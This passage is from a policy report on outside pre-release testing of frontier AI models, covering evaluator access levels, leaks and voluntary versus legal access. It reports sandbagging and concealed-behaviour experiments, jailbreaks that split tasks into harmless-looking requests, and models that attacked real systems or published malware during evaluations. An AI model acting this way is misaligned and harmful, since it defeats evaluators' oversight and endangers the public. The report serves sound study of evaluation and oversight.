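Most countries are outside the network, and its members do not have equal influence. Adan and colleagues examined the three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing results. Kenya, the only African member, translated prompts and graded answers in the language exercise. In the agent exercise, it also wrote ten new fraud tasks, covering phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and set the scoring.

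Adan and colleagues use the term "control gap" for cases where a country can contribute expertise but can't decide what to test, run the test or repeat it later. They found a similar pattern in 12 African evaluation projects, where teams that designed their own tests still depended on free computing credits or short-term grants. None of the projects that compared models' abilities recorded having access to a model before its release, so their results came too late to influence a release.

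Canada also has no documented record of running models in the exercises, so poverty does not fully explain the gap. Published reports cannot show whether Kenya or Canada wanted a larger role. A small institute may reasonably prefer to contribute its language skills and let Singapore run the servers. But the AI graders performed worst in languages that included Kiswahili, and the Kenyan staff best placed to notice the problem had no control over the graders.

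Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This is easy to arrange with open models, which cost little to share apart from the computing, but would be much harder with an unreleased American model, as the British case shows. A sensible start would be to give Kenya the means to run its own fraud tests on models already on the market, which would not require the US government's permission.

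### China's place

China has the strongest developers outside the United States but is not a member of the network. Foreign institutes can test its open-weight models, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3, but only after release. Without China, the network therefore cannot warn about a Chinese open model before its release, which is the only time a warning could prevent harm.

There are good reasons not to invite Chinese officials to a joint test of an unreleased American model. They might learn how to steal it or copy its abilities, and the most useful test questions about cyberattacks reveal what the testers know about how to carry them out. Chinese laboratories would be just as reluctant to admit American officials.

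These reasons apply much less to testing methods. Both countries would benefit if Chinese developers tested for the same dangers before publishing weights, and a guide to good testing would reveal few secrets. China signed the declaration at Bletchley Park in 2023, takes part in the UN's discussions and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in 2025. The UN panel is a more realistic place for this exchange than the network, although its experts could only compare published evidence. Rival governments might later agree to warn each other if a model escaped control, since each would want to know before it became public.

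### The comparison with nuclear inspection

People who want an international body to verify promises about AI often compare it with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. They declare what they have, and inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals and cameras. If material is missing, the agency can report the state to the UN Security Council.

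The comparison works best for secrecy, because states have for decades admitted foreign inspectors to sensitive sites under rules that limit what the inspectors may see and repeat. The treaty also promises help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. An AI agreement could similarly reward countries outside the network for accepting common tests, for example by giving their defenders early access to models.

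AI models differ from nuclear material in ways that weaken the comparison with IAEA inspections. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and an inspector can weigh plutonium, but no equivalent measurement shows whether a model is dangerous. A model's test score depends on how skilfully the tester prompts it, as the pilot exercise showed, and a developer can make the model more capable after the inspector leaves. Someone can also copy its weights without removing anything from the building.

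Computing power is a closer match. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors might be able to check whether a declared data centre was being used as its owner said. Such checks could help verify a promise not to train models above a certain size. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, and inspectors would still not know how the finished model behaves.

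Nuclear safeguards have also had two limits that would matter for AI. Inspectors checked declared sites in Iraq for years while the country ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which was discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. The treaty also does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same safeguards as other countries. An AI treaty with a similar exemption would leave out the United States and China, whose companies make the models that most need testing.

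The IAEA is a useful precedent for handling secrets and checking declared equipment, but it does not show that an international body could test frontier models or make a great power accept inspections. A network that shares methods and results needs neither ability, and governments could expand it now.

### What an international arrangement would do

The network could write common access standards, which each member would have to build into its own laws or its agreements with developers. Developers would still grant access, and their home government could object, as the White House did in September. Members would divide the testing by skill, so one institute might examine cyberattacks while others tested in their own languages.

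The developer and its national authorities would still **decide on release and early users**, though allied governments could agree that defenders in each other's countries should get a dangerous model at the same time. The network could help **check those decisions** by comparing the developer's claims with several institutes' results, provided its members were free to publish those results. It could also pass on an urgent warning, but only the developer, or a government with power over the developer, could **withdraw access**.

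## How much access outside testers need and whether it can be given safely

Each institute or evaluator that tests a model adds people outside the company who can see or change part of it. Developers and security agencies worry that deep access will lead to leaks. Many evaluators worry more that shallow access will make them miss a danger and wrongly clear the model. Weighing these risks means asking what testers find with each increase in access and what they could expose.

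### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues divide a tester's access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. Access to the model ranges from asking it questions to changing its internals. The information can cover the training data, the tools and instructions the model will have in use, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards. Time is how long testers have before release.

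More of one kind of access can't fully make up for a lack of another. Some faults, such as a hidden trigger that changes how a model behaves, are very hard to find by asking the model questions, even with complete documents about its training. But deeper access can save time. Seeing the model's word probabilities, for example, reduces the number of runs a tester needs, which helps if the developer allows only a week. Long internal reports are less useful to a tester in a hurry, who may not have time to read them.

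Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into access levels, and each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Questions and answers; helpful-only version; versions from earlier in training; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the tester's own data; word probabilities; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | Full view and control of activations; free choice of fine-tuning method; direct access to the filters |
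| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data; system prompt (the model's standing instructions) and tools; brief assurances about internal results; design and performance of safeguards | Settings and data connections in use; detailed description of the developer's test methods | Detailed contents of datasets; full internal test reports; filter thresholds; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
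| Might suit | A minor update or a low-risk new model | A significant jump in ability | A very large jump, when release depends on the results, or when privacy tools make deep access safe |
| Standard in the EU's Code of Practice | "Best practice" | "State of the art" | "More innovative" |

The last row is Charnock and colleagues' reading of the Code, which lists these three standards for "appropriate" access but does not specify what each requires. They based it largely on what developers had already done. Black-box access before release was common enough to count as best practice. Developers had offered parts of AL2 at various times, such as fine-tuning, and OpenAI and Anthropic had given the British and American institutes details of their safeguards. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so they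 placed AL3 beyond the state of the art. They think developers could provide AL2 now, but acknowledge that they could see only public information about current practice and that others may read the Code differently.

Some important tests fall short of even AL1. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026, half the AL1 minimum.

The definitions of these levels also vary. Hurel and colleagues adopted the same three levels for their work at RUSI but put the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues include both in AL1. A contract that promises "AL1 access" would therefore need to list what the tester gets.

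### A worked example of a missed danger

Suppose a model can give real help with a dangerous task. The customer version nearly always refuses, and helps in only 1 attempt in 1,000. The helpful-only version doesn't refuse, but the task is hard, so it succeeds in 1 attempt in 50. With these invented numbers, testers using the helpful-only version would see the model succeed 20 times as often.

If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The results below assume 100 attempts a day.

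| Attempts | Chance of detection, customer version | Chance of detection, helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (one day) | 9.5% | 86.7% |
| 500 (one working week) | 39.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 2,000 (20 business days) | 86.5% | Over 99.9% |

A tester who spends a week on the customer version will probably not see any attempt succeed. After 500 failed attempts, the tester can conclude only that the success rate is likely to be below about 0.6%, six times the true rate of 0.1%. If users make 100,000 attempts after release, about 100 will succeed.

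One day with the helpful-only version is as good as 20 days with the customer version. AL1 includes both the extra time and the helpful-only version, so testers can avoid this kind of miss without seeing the model's internals. They still need the customer version, because testing the helpful-only version can't show how well the safeguards work.

If a model never displays the ability during the test, *p* in the formula is zero, and no number of attempts would reveal it. This could happen if the model recognises the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. It could also happen if training has suppressed the ability so well that the testers' questions don't bring it out, although someone could still recover it by altering the model. The case for AL2 and AL3 depends mostly on situations like these.

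### Experiments with deeper access

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on black-box access. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and their own assumptions influence which ones they choose. They may also mistake the cause of a model's behavior because they don't know how the model produced it. Later experiments have tested parts of this argument on models with known faults.

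The clearest evidence for giving testers deeper access comes from attempts to recover suppressed knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model. These versions had been trained to suppress knowledge of biology that could be misused. The researchers tried to recover it, either with prompts alone or by changing the model itself. On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompts. On 60, fine-tuning did at least as well as prompting techniques that Britain's AISI had developed privately.

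The gap between what prompting revealed and what changing the model revealed could be very large. The original model answered 70% of questions correctly on a multiple-choice biology test. One of the most successful suppression methods lowered the score to 26%, about the same as guessing. The best prompts raised it only to 28%, but changing the model raised it to 66%. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

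For a model with published weights, this is a strong reason to test with fine-tuning, since anyone who downloads the model can do the same. The case is weaker for closed models, because their users often can't fine-tune them. For those models, fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered prompt might achieve, and that estimate could be much too high. All 65 versions also came from one small model.

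Sandbagging has proved harder to detect. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team at AISI and the research organisation FAR.AI prepared five models. It trained two, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, to do worse in tests than they could. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits meant to mislead the investigators. A second team had 160 person-hours to work out which were which, and could question the models, read their answers and check their activations for signs of deception.

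The investigators classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, and with permission to train the models, they identified the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

The game doesn't cleanly compare black-box and white-box access, because the investigators could examine activations from the start and had extra time in the second phase. But it did show one clear benefit of training, which restored the sandbagging models to full performance with a single correct example of how to answer a test question. Some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This ambiguity is a serious problem for a tester who wants to know whether a model is deceptive,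 though it matters little to one who wants to know the most the model can do.

Looking inside a model has a weaker record. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI system to write many varied texts for the model to continue, and needed no access to the model's internals.

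White-box tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models to audit. On the models trained most strongly against confessing, its success rate was three or four percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the agent often had a useful clue but failed to follow it up, or wasted time on false leads. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a human specialist might have got more from the same tools. The results therefore depend on the investigator's skill as well as the access.

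The experiments support giving testers fine-tuning access, which Charnock and colleagues put in AL2, more strongly than they support the full view of a model's internals that distinguishes AL3. None of the experiments used a closed frontier model, so the size of the benefit for those models is unknown. Large models may hide things better than small ones, but their testers may also have better tools.

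### Known leaks

The most damaging known leak involving outside researchers happened in 2023. Hurel and colleagues describe how Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers without adequately restricting access to the underlying files. Someone then published the full model, including its weights, on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, and Meta could not get it back.

Leaks of interface access are easier to stop. Goldman (2024) reports in *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* that early testers of OpenAI's unreleased video model publicly shared access to it to protest how the company treated them. OpenAI shut off access after about three hours, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora Video Tool Leaked by Artists Recruited as Beta Testers*.

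But a developer can only shut off access it knows about. In April 2026, a small group in a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). One member's work for an Anthropic contractor helped the group find the model. The group reportedly still had access when the story appeared about two weeks later, but had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

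None of these leaks came from an organisation hired or invited to evaluate a model's safety. METR's two security incidents in 2026 were near-misses, as far as METR knows. This is mildly reassuring, but few evaluators have had deep access to a closed model, and Hurel and colleagues point out that companies disclose few incidents. A developer's own staff can be a risk too. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's computing systems for training AI.

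Evaluators can also cause harm without leaking anything, by losing control of the model they are testing. This happened in the three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither the company nor Irregular, the evaluator that supplied the test environment, had realised that the environment was connected to the internet. In one run, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers within about an hour.

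This danger comes from what the model can reach, but the access levels describe only how much the tester can see. An AL1 test with an open internet connection may therefore be more dangerous to the public than an AL3 test in a sealed laboratory.

### The risks mapped by RUSI's taskforce

Hurel and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to match kinds of access to security risks. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all, including people from developers, evaluators and government. Google supported the project. The work covers closed models and private evaluators but not testing by government regulators.

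The taskforce identified seven risks:

- theft of a working copy of the model;
- reconstruction of the model from knowledge of how the developer built it;
- manipulation, such as planting a hidden trigger;
- ways round the safeguards;
- accidental exposure of sensitive information;
- stolen credentials, such as passwords and access keys;
- access that continues after it should have ended.

It treated "weaponisation", the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. It then rated how much each kind of access contributes to each risk.

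| Kind of access | Level in RUSI's matrix | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading outputs | AL1–AL2 | Ways round the safeguards |
| Configuration, such as system prompts | AL1–AL2 | None |
| Test data and results | AL1–AL2 | Accidental exposure |
| Tools and outside connections | AL1–AL2 | Continued access |
| Reading the model's internals | AL2–AL3 | Theft; accidental exposure |
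| Changing the model's internals | AL2–AL3 | Manipulation; ways round the safeguards; weaponisation; continued access |
| Training data | AL2–AL3 | Reconstruction; accidental exposure |
| Servers that run the model | AL2–AL3 | Stolen credentials; continued access |

A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that one is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say some of the threats are still theoretical. The matrix is therefore a good guide to where a developer should put its defences, but it can't show whether the risk of admitting a particular evaluator outweighs the benefit.

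Some of the risks exist even without evaluators. For example, a competitor can train its own model on another model's answers, and in 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this. Anyone with a customer account can attempt it, so a few more accounts for testers add little risk. Giving testers a helpful-only version adds more risk, because customers normally can't use one and a stolen tester's account could give a criminal help that the public model would refuse.

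The matrix rates changing a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, but fine-tuning is the step beyond AL1 with the best experimental support. Testers can avoid the most harmful case, changing the model that everybody uses, by fine-tuning a separate copy that the developer deletes afterwards. That copy could still help a criminal who obtained it, so the developer would have to guard it like any other model without safeguards.

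### Safeguards and their limits

The most useful protection is an interface that lets testers work on a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. It can support fine-tuning and some work on the model's internals. It would have prevented a leak like LLaMA's, because the researchers would never have had the files. But Charnock and colleagues warn that detailed outputs can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and full access to activations reveals more. The developer also has to build the interface, which may not support experiments that nobody planned for.

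For the deepest access, testers can work at the developer's offices, using company machines and reading documents in a supervised room. Inspectors in finance and medicine already work under similar arrangements. Working on site makes files harder to copy, but testers will remember what they learn, and an evaluator with several clients might unintentionally pass one company's ideas to another. Hosting testers also takes time from the developer's staff, who may be busy with the same release.

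A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that can run a test without showing the developer the tester's questions or showing the tester the model's weights. Keeping the questions confidential would be valuable because a developer that sees them can train its next model to pass the test. However, enclaves are still cumbersome, partly because everyone involved has to be online at the same time. Charnock and colleagues think such privacy tools need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them for very large computations.

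Other safeguards deal with people and accounts. Hurel and colleagues recommend screening testers, checking an evaluator's own security before granting access, and making accounts expire automatically. Screening can exclude people with obvious conflicts of interest or a poor record, but it may not catch testers who later turn against the company, as the invited artists who leaked Sora did when they became angry with OpenAI. Automatic expiry takes little effort and closes forgotten accounts, but it doesn't prevent misuse while an account is valid.

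Audit trails record who connected to a model and what they did. They can expose a stolen account early and help trace a leak, but only if someone reads them. They also show the developer how the evaluator tests, which is why the European Commission can have logging turned off during its own evaluations. As a compromise, a third party could hold the detailed records and open them only after an incident.

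The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are a reason to require containment as well. Anthropic concluded that it and Irregular should have checked every route to the internet before the tests and watched the runs as they happened. It now wants test environments, including those of outside suppliers, to meet the same security standard as any other system that runs its models. The rule makes sense at every access level, because the models in those runs already lacked the filters and monitoring that protect the public versions.

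Most of these measures burden the developer more than the evaluator. Hurel and colleagues make the developer responsible for all the technical controls in their plan and divide responsibility for most of the others between the two sides. A developer could therefore refuse access by citing a lack of staff, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was the real reason. Shared standards would help, since the two sides would not have to negotiate every safeguard from scratch.

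On present evidence, developers should first provide all of AL1, including the helpful-only version and the full 20 days. For a model much more capable than earlier ones, letting evaluators fine-tune a separate copy on the developer's servers also looks worth the risk. The case for routine AL3 access is much less certain, but a few trials with trusted evaluators on site would show whether it helps them find anything more.

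### A comparison that could settle the dispute

A fair experiment would give similar teams different levels of access to the same models. A developer could use a closed model that it has already replaced, so that a leak would do less damage. It would make several dozen copies and plant a known danger in some of them. An outside body would then randomly assign teams to AL1, AL2 or AL3, without telling them which copies were dangerous.

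All the teams should have the same number of working hours, unlike those in Taylor and colleagues' game. Another group should get AL1 access with extra time and computing power worth about as much as the deeper access costs the developer. Without that group, the experiment could show that AL3 is better than AL1, but not whether it is the best use of the money.

The organisers would count the dangers each team found and the harmless models it wrongly flagged as dangerous. They would also ask whether each finding would have changed a release decision, because a subtle fault that wouldn't is a weak reason to take a security risk. They would need roughly 100 independent audits at each level of access to distinguish reliably between a 40% and a 60% detection rate. That is a lot for human teams, but AI investigators could do most of the audits and human specialists could repeat a sample.

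The risk of leaks needs a separate test. Security specialists could try to steal marked dummy files from the interface, the on-site room and the enclave. Developers and evaluators could also publish their security incidents, along with how many people had access and for how long, because nobody outside the companies can currently calculate how often a given kind of access leads to a leak.

If AL1 teams with more time did as well as AL3 teams, developers would have a good reason to refuse the deepest access, but they would have to give testers the extra time. If only AL3 teams found some serious dangers, refusing that access would be much harder to defend, and the main question would be whether the safeguards were strong enough. Planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally in training, as Sheshadri and colleagues warn about their own models, so even a good result for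 AL1 would need to be checked against real faults that developers discover later.

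## Whether access that depends on the developer's consent is reliable

Agreeing on the right level of access helps only if the developer then grants it. Developers and most supporters of state institutes both assume that outside testers will get enough access, early enough, even if the law doesn't require it and a test could delay a release. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a developer risks much more by admitting testers when a bad result could let a competitor launch first than when it expects the model to pass.

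### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024) lists biosecurity among the risks these tests were to cover. The companies also promised to make it easier for outsiders to find and report flaws.

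In November 2023, the countries at the Bletchley Park summit signed a declaration that supported research on safety testing. In a separate session, governments agreed to work with suitable outside organisations on the tests. British press releases and news reports then said the companies had promised to give Britain's institute, AISI, their models before release. But the published outcome of the session did not specify any models, dates or kinds of access, so nobody could later show that a company had broken its promise.

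The promises made in Seoul in May 2024 covered more companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, but were just as flexible. The companies promised to consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate" and to explain "how, if at all," outsiders were involved in assessing risks. A company could therefore keep its promise without giving outside testers any access, as long as it disclosed that it hadn't involved them.

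Developers faced some legal pressure during these years. In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make developers give the Commerce Department their safety test results. The order did not require access to the models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Still, some of the early cooperation took place while companies had reason to expect more rules.

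### The shortage of access in 2024

METR, then called ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. A year later, no public record showed that METR had tested another model before release. Google DeepMind had shared a model with AISI only to a limited extent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Anthropic had also said that working with METR took a lot of scientific and engineering support.

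Google's testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro shows what access was already possible in early 2024. The company let a small number of outside groups question an unreleased version for several weeks and turn its safety filters down or off. Some groups worked on it full-time, while others spent one to three days a week. Google chose and paid the groups, so the arrangement was better on access than on independence.

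Harrington and Vermeulen surveyed six developers of closed models that year: OpenAI, Google, Cohere, Anthropic, Midjourney and Inflection. They found that some used outside researchers before release, mostly to study risks the company already considered important. Because the developers controlled access, they could favour research less threatening to their business. Researchers who tested a public model without an invitation could lose their accounts, and few developers had an adequate appeals process.

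This finding is more worrying than a shortage of access alone, because a developer could admit many testers and still avoid the questions it least wanted asked. Harrington and Vermeulen therefore recommended a programme in which an independent body, rather than the developer, would decide which researchers get access.

Access improved later in 2024, when the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. By the end of 2025, AISI had assessed 30 models, but access was still voluntary and developers chose what to share.

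### What outsiders could test in 2026

Anthropic's releases from June to November 2026 are useful to compare because METR examined most of them and published a summary each time. The table combines those summaries with Anthropic's system cards and press reports.

| Models and release date | Outside testers before release | Known terms of access | Where the findings appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5, 9 June | METR, AISI, US government testers, private firms | METR worked through an API (a programming interface) and received a little company information | METR's summary; Anthropic's announcements |
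| Opus 5, July | AISI | Tests on simulated networks | Anthropic's system card |
| Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, 1 September | METR, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs, Gray Swan; not AISI | METR had 10 business days, could see the model's reasoning and received much more company information; Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours | METR's summary; Anthropic's system card |
| Opus 5.5, 22 September | METR; not AISI, according to press reports | METR had 10 business days through an API | METR's summary |
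| Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, 9 November | METR; apparently AISI | METR worked through an API, received some company information and recorded its observations by 23 September | METR's summary |

The information METR received grew quickly. For Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and got only a little extra evidence from Anthropic. Three months later, METR (2026) received Mythos 5.1's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI's effect on research. METR also used a source that it could not disclose.

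By September, METR was relying mainly on this information from Anthropic, complemented by its own tests. METR could consider far more evidence than it could have produced in ten days, but it depended more on Anthropic's honesty because it could check only some of that evidence itself. Anthropic could again edit the summary.

The time given to outside evaluators has improved less. Ten business days is twice what outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had in 2025, but half of what the EU's Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations. It may also be less than Google gave its testers in early 2024.

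METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 much earlier and dated its observations 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, which left Anthropic plenty of time to respond. But it tested a snapshot that it elsewhere called an early version of the model. Early testing gives the developer time to act on the findings, but makes them less likely to apply to the released product. A good agreement would therefore include a short second test of the final version.

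Anthropic reported in its system card for Mythos 5.1 that it ran most of the evaluations in-house and that outside testers' input contributed to its launch decisions. It engages those testers under the framework it wrote to comply with the EU's code and California's law. At least some of this "voluntary" testing is therefore a response to regulation, even though neither set of rules gives a particular tester a right to access the model.

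Trajectory Labs sent more than 6,500 requests to Fable 5.1 and reported 11 possible ways around its safeguards. After reviewing the transcripts, Anthropic said that one was permitted repair work and that the other ten split the task into harmless-looking requests that its rules allowed. In four of those ten cases, the testers produced a working attack, but they needed help from a weaker model. Anthropic expected weaker models to be able to do the same on their own. Anthropic may be right, and it deserves credit for the detail, but readers learned about the tests from the company whose safeguards were tested.

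### Other developers

Developers other than Anthropic also allow outside testing. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in METR's pilot study of AI agents working inside companies. Google DeepMind and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the US institute, CAISI, test models before release.

These examples are hard to compare with the table. The pilot studied the use of models inside companies, and the public can't learn from a general agreement with CAISI which models CAISI tested, how deeply or for how long. CAISI and AISI assessed Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model, only after its release, too late for the developer to hold it back in response to the findings.

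Anthropic has offered outsiders unusually deep access, and in September it promised independent evaluators a permanent place inside the company. Its record is therefore better evidence of what a fairly willing developer will do than of what the whole industry will do.

### The models AISI did not receive

Even Anthropic, a fairly willing developer, left out AISI, its best-known state tester, twice in September. AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and its director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged this, as Stan reported. According to Kelly, Anthropic refused access for the second time in a month with Opus 5.5, one of the models covered by the White House's request to let US agencies test first.

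Anthropic's restriction of Mythos 5.1 to American organisations does not fully explain why AISI could not test it. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that Mythos 5 had also been restricted to selected American organisations, but AISI had still tested it.

METR had ten business days with each of the two models that AISI missed, so a lack of time or staff at Anthropic is not a convincing explanation either, though AISI's cyber tests may have been harder to support. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test in July, Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment. A pause was reasonable while the company fixed the problem, but it would not justify keeping AISI from safer work, such as studying how the model persuades people.

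Mythos 5.1 also needed outside attention. According to eWeek, it took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in an Anthropic simulation, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic cautioned that these figures do not predict how the model behaves in the real world. AISI was well placed to check the improvement because its own test had exposed the problem.

In October the White House reversed its request, according to press reports. Developers were free to share models with AISI again, but AISI had no right to receive them. The Straits Times reported that on 9 October President Trump's AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models. The administration was thus becoming firmer about reporting while access stayed optional.

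AISI seems to have resumed its work soon afterwards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on UK AISI testing in the system card for Mythos 5.2. This quick recovery is a point in favour of the voluntary system, but AISI could not end the interruption itself, and developers released several important models in the meantime.

### Whether an outside test has delayed a release

Government testers have led developers to change their products. CAISI's findings led OpenAI to fix ChatGPT Agent, and government testers prompted Anthropic to redesign part of its filters. But neither case shows a developer postponing a launch because an outsider asked it to.

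The best-known delays and restrictions of 2026 had other causes. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its capabilities and gave the same reason for restricting Mythos 5. OpenAI postponed Astra on its own initiative and delayed the broad launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The release of Fable 5 comes closest to one that changed because of an outside finding. But Amazon's researchers found a way around the model's safeguards only after the release, and Anthropic took the model offline because of the export-control letter, whose reasoning the company disputed. If anything, the case shows that a company might not withdraw a model voluntarily when it disagrees with outsiders about the danger.

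The lack of a clear case has an innocent explanation. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk from its current models is low, so it had no reason to demand a delay. A developer might also fix a flaw before the planned date, or postpone a launch it had never announced. The record is therefore too thin to show that developers ignore bad results. It also doesn't show that they will wait for a test when waiting is expensive, because the public has not yet seen them face that choice.

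### Five explanations for missing access

Government requests are the best-supported explanation for the September omissions, at least for Opus 5.5. They also fit the administration's wider control over early users, which *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July. The explanation is less certain for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic withheld that model before the request became public.

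A legal duty would help here only if the right country imposed it. An American law could require developers to give CAISI access, but it would not secure access for AISI unless Congress extended the duty to cover it. A British law could leave a company facing conflicting demands from the two governments. It might still strengthen Britain's position, because Washington would be asking the company to break an ally's law rather than delay voluntary access. An agreement between the two governments would be a more direct solution.

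Security is a good reason to limit some tests, particularly after the July incident, but it is a poor excuse if nobody outside the company can check the developer's claim. A law could require the developer to state the danger in writing and offer a safer alternative, such as a test without an internet connection. The law should also allow short postponements, because a fixed deadline for access could force a dangerous test to go ahead before anyone has repaired the containment.

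Pressure to release models quickly probably explains some of the short testing periods. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched new models on 22 September, which suggests that a delay of several weeks would put either at a serious disadvantage. Nobody has shown that competition caused the ten-day limit, but developers clearly have an incentive to keep testing short. A legal duty would help most with this problem, because if every leading developer had to allow 20 business days, none would lose ground to a less careful rival in the same jurisdiction.

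**A shortage of qualified testers** would remain even if developers cooperated fully. METR could not put an upper limit on Mythos 5's abilities, mainly because it had too few tasks that were hard enough. Another month with the model would not have solved this unless METR had used the time to build better tests. A law could create demand for testers and help to pay for them, but training them would take time. If the law immediately required outside testing of every model, developers might hire inexperienced firms just to comply.

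**Bad faith**, meaning that a developer avoids tests because it expects them to go badly, is the most serious explanation and has the least direct evidence. Anthropic let METR publish sharp criticism of its risk report, which a company with that motive would not normally do. But Harrington and Vermeulen's findings show that developers can avoid awkward questions without openly refusing anyone. The best remedy would be a regulator that chooses the testers and can fine companies for misleading them. A dishonest developer could still hand over a weakened version of its model, so the regulator would also need records showing which version customers use.

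### Whether a duty would lead to minimal compliance

Supporters of voluntary access fear that a company under a legal duty would give testers only what the law requires. In the September test of Mythos 5.1, the evidence METR relied on most came from Anthropic's answers to its questionnaire, the interview Anthropic arranged and the 212 scores it shared. A law requiring 20 business days of API access would have given METR twice as long with the model, but Anthropic could have complied without providing any of that evidence.

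This is a strong argument against a narrow law but a weaker one against having any law, because a statute could require information as well as access, as the EU's already does. Engineers' willingness to volunteer facts that no official thought to request would be harder to preserve.

So far, there is little sign that regulation has made Anthropic less cooperative. The company expanded METR's access in the same months that the EU's enforcement powers took effect. This is only mildly reassuring, because the current rules demand fairly little of developers and the Commission has yet to order a full evaluation of a model. Developers are more likely to do only what the law requires if the law becomes stricter.

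Developers that already share a lot might cut back to a legal minimum, but even grudging compliance would be an improvement from those that share almost nothing. The case for a legal duty therefore rests mostly on the least willing developers and the least convenient tests. A sensible law would set a minimum for those cases and leave companies free to agree to more.

On the evidence so far, access by consent has been useful, but a government cannot rely on it when making plans. It has produced real findings and, at Anthropic, given testers much better information. It has often given testers less time than the EU code considers adequate. It has also stopped at short notice for reasons that testers could not challenge.

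### Records that could settle the question

System cards mostly describe tests that happened. To judge how reliable access is, outsiders would also need to know which requests developers refused, shortened or never answered. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, for example, compares the transparency of several companies' cards but does not evaluate the models.

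A shared register would fill this gap. For each major model, evaluators and developers would record:

- who asked for access, when, and what they wanted to test;
- what the developer provided, and when it had a version ready to share;
- the developer's reason for any refusal or delay, including a government request;
- what the testers found, and whether the release changed as a result.

A trusted body could keep sensitive entries confidential for a year before publishing them. The register would have to include informal enquiries, because an evaluator that expects a refusal may never make a formal request.

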